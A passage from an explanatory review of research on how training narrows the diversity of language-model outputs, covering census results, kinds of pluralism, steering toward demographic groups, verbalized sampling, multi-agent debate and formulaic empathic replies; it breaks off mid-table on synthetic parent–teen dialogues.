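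An older GPT model may therefore run at the temperature the researcher requests, while a newer one runs at a temperature only OpenAI knows. If that temperature is lower, the newer model's outputs will look less varied even if its underlying distribution is equally wide. The same doubt applies to Patel and colleagues' results, because they also requested a temperature of 1 through OpenRouter.

Parikh limited the effect of temperature by scoring only each model's most frequent answer, which depends much less on temperature. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the original. Temperature therefore can't explain most of the differences in how conventional the models' most frequent answers are, but it remains a serious problem for measures of diversity within a model.

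Many recent models also produce a hidden chain of reasoning before they answer, which the assistants of 2023 didn't do. Parikh could switch reasoning off in 25 models. Their average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the provider's default setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers with the default setting.

That difference of 0.56 bits is large compared with the trend. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6.1 Sol, the score fell by 0.82 bits, from 2.06 to 1.24. The 0.56 is an average over other models, so one can't simply subtract it from the 0.82, but reasoning could account for much of what looks like a change in the model's distribution. Patel and colleagues include only release order in their regression, so their trend may also partly reflect the spread of reasoning.

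The pool of answers could also bias the census. Because most of the 105 models are recent, an old model might look original only because typical answers have changed since its release. Parikh rescored the models against pools drawn equally from three periods, and the ranking hardly changed. The effects of size, provider and the amount of later training are harder to separate, since newer models often differ from older ones in all three.

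### Has each model become less varied?

The census also gives the number of distinct answers per model, a direct measure of within-model diversity. The last column of the table converts Parikh's percentages into the approximate number of distinct answers in eight attempts at the same prompt, where the minimum is 1.

| Model | Surprisal (bits) | Distinct answers in eight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.06 | 2.6 |
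| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.70 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 1.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo was already nearly as repetitive as GPT-6.1 Sol, but its answers were less like those of other models. The main change between these two releases was therefore in which answers the model repeated.

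Claude's reversal also reflects differences between models more than variety within one. Sonnet 5.5 has nearly twice the surprisal of Opus 4.5 but gives only slightly more answers per prompt. When asked for a cheese, Fable 5 named gouda in all eight attempts, while most models usually named another. Someone who asks both Fable 5 and a rival model will see more variety than before, but someone who repeats the question to Fable 5 will keep getting gouda.

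There is less evidence on how within-model diversity has changed across generations for longer answers. In the 15 newer models they tested, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models. The two studies used different prompts, so a small change in either direction could have gone unnoticed, but a large recovery of variety is unlikely.

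The best-supported finding is that answers from different providers have probably become somewhat more alike since 2023. Several model lineages also give more conventional one-word answers than they used to. No study has repeatedly sampled a long series of models on stories or essays under settings known to be equal, so nobody knows whether individual models have kept losing variety in longer texts from one generation to the next.

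### Why a single word says little about viewpoint

The sentimental storyteller and the trade-union pamphleteer could both name an oak. If a model stops naming elms, its entropy falls, but the lost bits may contain no information about what kind of author is writing. A single word is also too short for a perspective to persist, so the test of whether a story's opening helps predict its ending doesn't apply.

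Some prompts are closer to questions about values. When asked to name a virtue, the models chose honesty most often, but in only 23% of answers, making virtue one of the least concentrated categories. Even there, a different word doesn't necessarily reflect a different outlook. The same word can also express different outlooks, since a moralist and a swindler might both answer "honesty", and only a longer text would show how differently they meant it.

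Parikh acknowledges that the census doesn't measure tone, style or the structure of longer texts. Its prompts also never specify a particular kind of author, so it can measure at most how much a default answer dominates.

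## What the lost outputs contained, and whether prompts still reach them

The outputs that training makes rarer could be errors, rewordings or viewpoints. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the removal of errors from real narrowing of the outputs, but nobody can check an opinion that way. If a user asks whether the state should pay lighthouse keepers a pension, several answers are reasonable, so researchers first have to decide what it would mean for a model to keep them all.

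### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralism. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question, usually in one long reply. An answer is reasonable if it has some, but not conclusive, evidence behind it, or if large parts of the population accept it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully takes on a perspective that the user specifies, such as a culture or a school of thought. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as the members of some chosen population do.

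Suppose that 60% of a population supports a pension for keepers and 40% opposes it.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Every reply sets out the case for the pension and the case against it |
| Steerable | It argues for the pension when a user asks for a trade unionist's view, and against it when a user asks for a tax campaigner's |
| Distributional | Of 100 replies, about 60 support the pension and 40 oppose it |

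Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict. If all 100 replies set out both sides, they satisfy Overton pluralism but don't match the distribution of views in a population where everyone takes a side.

An unresponsive model, one that can't write in a requested voice, lacks steerable pluralism. Dominance is harder to match to a definition, because a model that writes as the sentimental storyteller 98% of the time has perfect distributional pluralism if 98% of the chosen population are sentimental storytellers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the choice of people, whether a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup, as a separate question.

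Sorensen and colleagues suspected that training a model as an assistant reduces distributional pluralism, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data and later training doesn't. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice surveys with people's answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the assistant model's answers were further from the human answers than its base model's were. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the distance from American respondents' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

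The base models weren't close to people either. Japanese and American respondents were only 0.26 apart, and Llama 2's base model was further than that from the Americans. Training then increased the distance.

### What the longer answers keep

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether training removes useful content or packs it into fewer, longer answers. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. They compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2: the base model, the same model with instructions and example answers in its prompt, and Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained as an assistant. Each version answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.5.

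The similarity of two answers is the number of word stems found in both divided by the number found in at least one. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. The last column gives the average answer length as a multiple of the base model's.

| Questions | Version | Word overlap | Helpfulness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Base | 0.17 | 2.21 | 1 |
| Controversial | Base with examples | 0.23 | 4.00 | 5.5 |
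| Controversial | Chat | 0.36 | 4.78 | 11.1 |
| Open-ended | Base | 0.11 | 3.08 | 1 |
| Open-ended | Base with examples | 0.24 | 4.34 | 1.8 |
| Open-ended | Chat | 0.34 | 4.94 | 3.7 |

Chat had lost diversity by the usual measure. To find out what it had lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how fully Chat's answer to each open-ended question covered the information in each of the base model's answers. Base answers with material that Chat's lacked were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what Chat had already included.

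GPT-4 labelled each answer to the controversial questions "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while Chat answered "both" much more often. Chat's five answers to the same question were also more likely to have the same label. Lake and colleagues conclude that training had replaced distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism.

This is good evidence that much of the content that seems lost on such questions has only been repackaged, but the test is poorly suited to rare viewpoints. If the trade-union pamphleteer writes 2% of a base model's answers, five samples have less than a 10% chance of including him, and a temperature of 0.5 probably lowers that chance further. The judge, GPT-4, is itself an assistant and might well give a furious pamphlet a low mark for helpfulness. The test would then count the pamphlet as content that the model was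 right to drop. Lake and colleagues warn that their results don't show that models handle diverse viewpoints well in general.

### One voice that lists five views

A perspective includes a writer's attitudes and knowledge as well as his claims. The sentence "Some argue that keepers deserve a pension because of their isolation" keeps the pamphleteer's claim but loses his anger, his knowledge of what keepers pay in rent, and his refusal to treat the other side as respectable. If an assistant lists five views in that even tone, the reader gets all five positions from the single perspective of someone who finds every side worth hearing.

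The two ways of counting can give opposite results for the same change. Suppose a base model answers the pension question five times, with three answers in favour and two against. The entropy of its stances is 0.97 bits. If training makes all five answers present both sides, the entropy falls to zero, even though each reply now contains two views instead of one. People who ask only once are better informed, but the change hurts those who wanted to hear from a convinced supporter.

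The exchange is much harder to make in stories. An essay can set out several opinions in turn, but a lighthouse story that is sentimental in one paragraph and mocks sentiment in the next has a different implied author from either a sentimental story or a mocking one. Lake and colleagues' result therefore applies to questions where a reader wants information and doesn't much mind who provides it, and it doesn't refute Hamilton's argument about fiction.

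Overton pluralism also excludes much of the tail by definition. A view held by one person in a thousand, with little evidence behind it, isn't "reasonable" in Sorensen and colleagues' sense, so a model can leave it out and still score perfectly. The opposite risk is false balance, where the model presents a weak position as equal to a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a reply could state how much support each view has, but they add that language models are bad at this.

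Some developers now train models to give this kind of answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model that learns to give several views in one reply. It contrasts this with an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models specialised in different communities each contribute and another model merges their contributions into a summary, which is all the user reads.

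### Telling views from rewordings

To list five views, a model has to tell a new view from a rewording of an old one. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill using 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating website where users sort arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o expanded each opinion into five longer versions in the style of Reddit comments, which gave 3,810 arguments of about 100 words each.

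Nie and colleagues tested 12 models and a human baseline on three tasks: counting the distinct opinions in a paragraph that mixed several arguments, matching an argument to the opinion it came from, and judging which side a mixed paragraph favoured overall.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counting opinions, exactly right | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Counting opinions, average error | 0.94 | 1.01 |
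| Matching an argument to its opinion | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Matching it to the correct side | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Judging the overall side | 76.4% | 85.6% |

Nie and colleagues write that people beat every model by a clear margin, which is true of exact accuracy. But the best models matched people at getting near the right count and identifying the correct side.

On the 47 paragraphs that every model miscounted, 71.5% of the models' answers were too high because the models counted rewordings as separate opinions. A researcher who uses a language model to count the viewpoints in a set of outputs may therefore get an inflated number. People gave exactly the right count less than half the time, so even the correct count depends partly on how the website's users divided the arguments.

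The benchmark tests whether a model recognises views, and a model could recognise every one without being able to write convincingly from any of them. The way the benchmark was built illustrates this difference, since GPT-4o wrote the arguments for all 762 opinions.

### Steering a model towards a group

Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base model answer like Chat through prompting alone. When the prompt contained examples of Chat's answers and a summary of the answer they wanted, the closest of five base answers had a word overlap with Chat's of 0.33 on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 typically between two of Chat's own answers. The comparison favors the base model because it uses the best of five scores rather than an average, but the result agrees with Yang and Holtzman's. To find out whether the assistant can still produce the base model's other kinds of answers,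 researchers have to steer the assistant toward them.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made an early attempt with models that are now obsolete. They turned 15 polls by the Pew Research Center into 1,498 multiple-choice questions and compared nine models with Americans as a whole and with 60 demographic groups. Their score for the match between two sets of answers to a question is

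score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W, the Wasserstein distance, is how many steps along the scale the probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose there are four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and people choose them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that always chooses "a great deal" has a W of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, and so a score of only 0.67, although it picked the most popular answer.

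OpenAI's text-davinci-003 behaved much like this, typically giving one option a probability above 0.99. The table compares its scores with those of davinci, an OpenAI base model.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The scores fell most for conservatives but also fell for liberals. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003's answers had converged on the most common opinions of liberals and moderates, and expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. The lost outputs included both conservative views and the disagreement among liberals. The two models don't share a base model, so training may not account for the whole difference.

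Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Each prompt identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models moved only modestly closer to the requested group, and a model that was closer to some groups than to others before steering still was afterwards. The true effect may be smaller, because the score used whichever of the three prompts worked best on each question.

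These models therefore responded only partly to steering, but the results don't show that training was the cause, because the base models had the same difficulty. The smallest gap between groups after steering was in text-davinci-002, a trained model that Janus found gave nearly the same answer about bugs every time. A model can evidently collapse on a plain prompt and still respond to steering as well as its contemporaries.

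A model's ability to choose the answers a group would choose is also weak evidence that it has taken on the group's perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tests both whether models reach the same decisions as an organisation and whether they follow its process for making them. In one domain, models had similar accuracy on the decisions but differed greatly in how well they followed the process. A survey score could hide the same difference, since a model can learn that union members favour pensions without being able to reason or write like a union member.

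### Simulated populations

Showing that a model contains different people requires separating differences between people from each person's own inconsistency. The entropy formula also separates variety among authors from variety within one author. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, applied this distinction to what they call conceptual diversity, the variation in how individuals think about the same things.

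In their first task, the model named the colour it most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each of 150 simulated people did this twice for 199 words. In an earlier study, human participants had done the same with a palette of 88 colours. For each word,

score = average over people of |own − others| / √2

where "own" is the perceptual distance between one person's two choices and "others" is the average distance between the choices of different people. If someone's two choices are 10 apart and different people's choices are 40 apart, that person contributes 30 / √2, or about 21.

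Murthy and colleagues intend a high score to mean that people really differ, but random choice can also raise it, because the formula takes each person's absolute difference before averaging. Suppose everyone picks red or blue by tossing a coin, and the two colours are 80 apart. Each person's own choices are either 0 or 80 apart, and choices by different people are 40 apart on average. Everyone's difference is therefore 40, which gives a score of 28 even though the people are identical. But randomness can't push the score below the true gap, so a low score is still good evidence that the simulated people hardly differ.

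The second task was to judge which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The things were ten animals or ten American politicians. A statistical model grouped the simulated people by their answers and estimated the probability that they held more than one concept of each word among them. For real people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

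Murthy and colleagues simulated individuals either by raising the temperature to 1.5 or 2.0 or by putting a different text before the question for each individual. Some texts described a persona by race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Others were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, either intact or with the words shuffled.

No model reached the human score of 15.82 for colours, and only a few models without preference training reached the human level for concepts. Models with preference training generally scored lower than their counterparts without it, though the Gemma models were an exception in some conditions. Personas increased diversity less than the unrelated and shuffled sentences did. One would expect personas to increase it most if the models had kept many distinct people that a description could bring back. The advantage of meaningless text, at least for colours, may just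 be randomness.

The concept task gives clearer evidence. Two simulated people agreed with each other about as often as two real people do, or less often. Yet the grouping rarely found more than one concept among the simulated people, while real people's disagreements divided them into distinct groups. So a model's answers can be as varied as a human population's without containing that population's perspectives.

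The study provides less evidence about which stage of training was responsible. It compares five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and most of the models without preference training had already been through SFT. The only base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both tasks. Its partner was the only model trained on human preferences, so the remaining comparisons only cover preference training that used ratings by other models. Without a base model, these comparisons can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

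### Asking for a distribution

Unlike personas, verbalized sampling doesn't require the user to know which voice is missing. Zhang and colleagues propose this remedy alongside their account of typicality bias. They argue that a collapsed model's most likely response depends on the kind of request. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", it is one particular joke, and for "Tell me five jokes about coffee", it is a list of related jokes. If the user also asks for each joke's probability, the most likely response should be a list that resembles the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

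The procedure takes three steps:

1. The prompt asks for five responses, each with its text and a numerical probability.
2. It tells the model to sample them at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, so that each has a probability below 0.10.
3. The user repeats the request until there are enough responses. Thirty stories take six requests.

A user can get more unusual responses by lowering the probability threshold in the prompt, without access to the sampling settings. The model writes its probabilities as text, and they are not the ones the sampling program uses, but they can still be informative. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for American states in this way, the probabilities it stated, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus. When asked directly, models kept returning states such as California and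 Texas.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests, measured by the distance between embeddings. Larger models gained more. Zhang and colleagues also paid people to rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
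| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

They also measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at different stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30% throughout. Both kinds of request used the same weights, so prompts could still recover much of the variety that seemed lost, contrary to what Karouzos and colleagues concluded.

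Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the plain request had a coverage score of 92.8%. Asking for probabilities as well lowered it to 87.2%, and Zhang and colleagues' original prompt scored 77.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. In the human ratings, a list alone brought most of the gain for jokes, which are short, but very little for poems and stories. Length may therefore partly explain the disagreement, since probabilities could be useful for longer texts and unnecessary for short answers.

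Verbalized sampling has not solved mode collapse. *PRISM* (2026), a sampling paper unrelated to the question set of the same name, still describes trained models as concentrated on a few familiar kinds of answer. It argues that existing methods rarely let users get diverse answers on demand.

### New plots or new authors

In Zhang and colleagues' study, raters judged stories by their plots, poems by their style and jokes by their set-up and punchline. The gain for stories therefore went beyond new wording, but nobody measured whether the stance or the implied author had changed.

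Zhang and colleagues print examples that allow a rough check. The prompt was to begin a story with "Without a goodbye". In all three stories from direct requests, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia in one story, the last star in the universe goes out in another, and a DJ collapses behind his turntables in a third.

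The plots have little in common, but the narration is very similar. Each narrator solemnly describes an ending by naming what it lacked. The star's end "wasn't a violent explosion, no supernova spectacle, just a gentle fade", the music stops with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence", and the email story lists the kind words that the friend left out. The excerpts read like three ideas from one author, but this is only weak evidence, because there are just three of them and the required opening invites a sad story.

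The procedure may encourage this result. A model that writes five stories in one reply has the earlier ones in its context when it starts the next, and can make the new plot different from them. A single author can do the same when putting together a varied collection. To distinguish varied plots from distinct perspectives, researchers could specify the plot and ask for five versions with verbalized sampling. If readers who knew the plot still inferred five different authors, the method would have recovered perspectives. Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts for metaphors raise a similar doubt, since they made the most common idea less frequent without clearly adding new ones.

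### Which losses the studies support

The studies provide evidence about different losses, and most of them tested only one or two of the three.

| Study | Dominance | Unresponsiveness | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | Supported, for survey answers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lake and colleagues | Supported, as "both" replaces "yes" and "no" | Not tested | Supported for wording, but little helpful content lost |
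| Santurkar and colleagues | Supported | Partly supported, but base models had it too | Not tested |
| Murthy and colleagues | Weakly supported | Supported for personas, but not only after preference training | Not measured separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not tested for authors | Not tested for requested authors | Supported, and partly reversible by prompting |

PERSPECTRA isn't in the table because it tests how well models read opinions, not what they write.

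Sorensen and colleagues' results make training look worse than Lake and colleagues' do, but the two sets of results are compatible. When a model shifts from one-sided answers to balanced ones, it becomes less like a population whose members take sides, but each reply includes more views. The two teams would disagree only if one claimed that its measure captured everything worth keeping.

The conflict over prompting is similar. Zhang and colleagues recovered a good deal of variety with a prompt, whereas Murthy and colleagues' prompts produced nothing resembling a human population. Zhang and colleagues measured how different the texts were from each other, but a single inventive author can write very different texts. Murthy and colleagues looked for differences that stay consistent across a person's answers, which is closer to a perspective, though they used small models and tasks about colours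 and animals. Neither team asked a base model and its trained version to write the same story as the same specified kind of author, so the claim that training makes a model unable to write as someone else remains largely untested.

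## Whether dialogue loses diversity in the same way

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from single-voice text, such as stories, poems and one-turn answers. Hamilton asked whether conversations lose diversity too. A conversation has at least two speakers, and often only one of them is a model, so it can lose diversity in ways a story can't but can also gain it from the other speaker.

### What can vary in a conversation

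Suppose a model writes 100 conversations between a lighthouse keeper and a government inspector. Researchers could measure three things:

- variety across whole dialogues, meaning how much the 100 conversations differ in subject, course and outcome;
- variety of the next turn, meaning how much the keeper's reply changes when the model writes it many times after the same opening;
- difference between speakers, meaning how well a reader could tell the keeper's lines from the inspector's with the names removed.

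These measures can give different results. If all 100 conversations are copies of one quarrel, there is no variety across dialogues, but the two speakers may still be easy to tell apart. The conversations could also cover many subjects while both men talk in the same polite style.

The entropy of a whole dialogue is the sum of the entropies of its turns, each measured with the earlier turns known. For ten turns,

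H(T₁, …, T₁₀) = H(T₁) + H(T₂ | T₁) + … + H(T₁₀ | T₁, …, T₉)

Three bits are equivalent to eight equally likely replies, and 1 bit to two.

| Who writes the ten turns | Total bits | Equally likely dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| A model, at 3 bits a turn | 30 | about 1 billion |
| A model, at 1 bit a turn | 10 | 1,024 |
| A person, five turns at 3 bits, and a model, five turns at 1 bit | 20 | about 1 million |

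Going from eight choices to two at each of ten turns leaves about one in a million of the possible dialogues. That is still about a thousand, more than any user will read, but all of them could be in one voice. When a person takes part in the conversation, the total doubles from 10 bits to 20, but 15 of those come from the person. Counting distinct conversations in a chatbot's logs therefore partly measures how varied its users are.

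A model's replies can also vary for two different reasons:

H(reply) = H(reply | history) + I(reply; history)

Suppose people send two models the same eight messages, each equally often. The first model gives each message its own fixed reply. The second picks one of eight replies at random, whatever the message. Both have 3 bits of variety across conversations. But if researchers repeat one message many times, the first model gives the same reply every time and scores 0 bits, while the second still scores 3. A low score after a fixed history can therefore come from a model whose replies depend closely on what people say to it.

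### Why dialogue could lose more, or less

When one model writes every speaker, the same habits can affect all of them. If persona leakage introduces some of the Assistant's manners, a dialogue could lose part of two voices and the contrast between them, whereas a story would lose part of only one voice. Each turn also becomes context for the next. Yang and Holtzman found that a model's choices usually narrow as a text goes on, so two speakers who begin politely may soon be unlikely to quarrel.

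A person can interrupt this by bringing in facts, moods and objections that the model wouldn't have generated. Suppose a model's turn is conciliatory 90% of the time after a conciliatory turn and 60% of the time after a hostile one. If the model writes both speakers, about 86% of turns end up conciliatory. If a person writes every other turn and is conciliatory only half the time, whatever the model does, 75% of the same model's turns are conciliatory.

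This benefit depends on how much the model responds to what the other party says. It also disappears if the other party is another copy of the model with nothing new to contribute.

### Copies of one model in a debate

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same prompt, read one another's answers and revise their own. Developers use it to improve accuracy on tasks where the copies are meant to agree. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on creative work in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*.

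Five copies of a model answered each prompt independently. In each of two rounds, they then read all the other answers, criticised them and wrote new ones. Another copy of the model, acting as judge, then picked a winner. Nguyen and colleagues ran this process 15 times per prompt and computed the Vendi score for sets of five winners, so the score could range from 1 to 5. For comparison, they had the judge pick a winner from five independent answers with no discussion.

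| Task | Qwen3-8B, no discussion | Qwen3-8B, debate | Gemma-3-12B, no discussion | Gemma-3-12B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | 2.58 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.44 |
| Argumentative essays | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| Practical problems | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 1.60 |
| Creative writing | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.61 | 2.58 |

Debate lowered the score in seven of the eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the eighth, but the average fall was only 3% to 4%. Longer debates had a larger effect. Between one round and five, Qwen's score for scientific ideas fell from 2.54 to 2.38, while the judge's rating of their quality rose from 69.9 to 78.0.

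Some of this convergence came from the instructions. Each copy was prompted to combine the best elements of the other answers and build its new answer on the result. A debate in which each side had to defend its own idea might not converge in the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that when the speakers in a debate become more alike, the winners of separate debates must become more alike too, but the proof assumes its key step. Suppose five copies of a model always end up agreeing on the idea that one randomly chosen copy had at the start. The copies no longer differ by the end of the debate, yet separate debates produce as many different ideas as before. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement within a conversation separately from sameness across conversations.

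Their results with a different order of speaking support this objection. In the main experiment, all five copies wrote at the same time. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, they took turns, as people do, and each could read what earlier speakers had written in that round. The Vendi scores were 2.54 for scientific ideas and 1.52 for practical problems, the same as when a single copy answered alone. On those two tasks, debating in turns improved the answers without measurably reducing their variety.

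### Debates between different models

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the five copies of one model with models from five families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo) to test whether using copies had caused the loss.

| Task | Qwen only, no discussion | Qwen only, debate | Five models, no discussion | Five models, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | 2.58 | 2.47 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Practical problems | 1.52 | 1.48 | 2.89 | 2.63 |

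Debate still reduced variety, by about 4% for ideas and 9% for practical problems. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that debate itself caused the decline, rather than similarity between the models. But the makeup of the group mattered far more than debate did. Five different models that debated gave much more varied answers than copies of Qwen that did not interact.

This fits both sides of the argument, because new parties add variety and talking to each other removes some of it. The gain may overstate the added variety in ideas, though, because embeddings also reflect length and layout, which can differ between the winning answers when Gemma wins one debate and Mistral wins the next.

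A much larger mixed group exists on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that launched in January 2026 and allows only AI agents to post. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,438 posts from roughly the site's first five days. They found that many were about the agents' own identity and consciousness, and that the tone was mostly neutral.

Their method can't show how varied the posts are, because they fixed the number of topics at 150 when they ran BERTopic on the titles, then grouped the topics by hand into six themes. They also didn't analyze a human forum in the same way for comparison. The network of replies is more informative. A few agents received much of the attention, and agents seldom replied to those who had replied to them. Much of Moltbook was therefore closer to monologue than to conversation, which makes it a poor place to observe how speakers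 change one another.

### Templates in emotional support

Chatbots often talk with people in distress, who bring new context to the conversation. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) divides supportive writing into ten "tactics", including paraphrasing what the person wrote, validating feelings, giving advice, asking questions and sharing a similar experience of one's own.

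In the first study, three models and hired writers with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts, and human raters marked the tactics in each reply. The second study covered 1,000 posts, using replies from newer models in the same three families and highly rated comments by Reddit users. A language model marked the tactics in the second study.

Gueorguieva and colleagues then looked for a sequence that fit as many of the models' replies as possible. The sequence they found may open with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry". It continues with paraphrase and validation, then advice and information, and then alternates between encouragement and advice.

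| Study | Models' replies that fit | People's replies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 83–90% | 40% |
| Second | 60–83% | 6% |

The researchers built the template from the replies in the first study, so the second study is the fairer test of it. Most of the models' replies in the second study still fit the template, even though they answered very different problems.

How much less formulaic people are than models depends on which people are sampled. The template fit 40% of replies from the hired writers but only 6% of those from Reddit users, 68% of whom mentioned an experience of their own. A reply that opens with the writer's own story can't fit the template, which has no place for one. In the first study, 17% of the hired writers and none of the models disclosed anything about themselves. The models' replies lack the perspective of someone who has been through the same thing. Developers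 may have chosen this deliberately, since a model's claim to such a past would be false.

On average, the models used about as many different tactics per reply as the hired writers, between 5.1 and 5.5, and raters found the models' replies more empathic. The sameness appears only across many replies, so a person who writes to a chatbot once won't see it.

### The same moves from turn to turn

These were single replies, so they don't show whether a model changes its approach as a conversation goes on. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ten tactics in 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. They compared these with 50 conversations between people. They measured stickiness, the probability that a supporter who uses a tactic in one turn uses it again in their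 next turn.

| Supporter | Stickiness | Shared word pairs | Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.27 | 0.022 | 0.865 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.100 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.089 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.860 |

The models repeated a tactic about twice as often as people did, but BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, was nearly the same for all four. Two turns can share a purpose, such as giving advice, without sharing much content.

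Stickiness also rises when a tactic is common. If a model gave advice in 80% of its turns at random, advice would have a stickiness of 0.8 even though no turn influenced the next, and these models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns. Zhan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a tactic appeared after a turn without it. The previous turn made a large difference for the models but little for people, so how common a tactic is doesn't fully explain the models' stickiness. Users could explain some of the rest, because someone who wants advice throughout a conversation will keep getting it. The two sets of conversations also involved different people and problems, and all three models are old.

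Repetition may matter to the people talking to the model. Stickiness had a modest negative correlation (−0.29) with their willingness to talk to it again.

Zhan and colleagues then trained small models to vary their tactics. For each new reply, a program counts the sentences that use each tactic, adds 0.1 to every count to avoid zeros, and turns the counts into a distribution Q. It does the same for the previous reply to get P, and the model earns a reward for the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ P). If the previous reply had one sentence each of validation, advice and questioning, and the new one has the same three, the divergence is 0. If the new reply has one sentence each of three other tactics, it is about 1.8. Other rewards cover the number of tactics within a reply and the quality of its empathy, so a model gains little by changing tactics for no reason.

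In a 4-billion-parameter model, this training reduced stickiness by 26%, and it raised the empathy score by an average of 25% across two model sizes. Training for quality alone and training for varied wording each did worse on both measures. So training can add variety to conversation as well as remove it, if the reward measures the desired kind of variety.

### Conversations that differ in content but not in form

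A researcher who needs many conversations can have a model write every speaker's lines. Tabarsi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeTalkCoach* for talks between parents and teenagers about sexual health, which are too private to record. One agent plays the parent, another plays the child, and a third decides when to stop. They used GPT-4o mini to write 1,495 conversations and compared samples of these with the output of five other methods.

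They measured variety in two ways. The first was the average distance between the embeddings of whole dialogues. For the second, GPT-5 mini compared sets of dialogues and scored each set from 1 to 5 for variety in the situations, the parents' strategies and the course of the conversation. The last two columns give the overall scores from each head-to-head comparison.

| Method | Embedding distance | Method's score | SafeTalkCoach's score |
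|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: several dialogues in one request | 0.41 | 2.47 | 4.67 |
| Procedural: opening lines first, then dialogues | 0.30 | 3.07 | 4.40 |
| PSYDIAL: speakers with set personalities | 0.18 | 2.73 | 4.53 |
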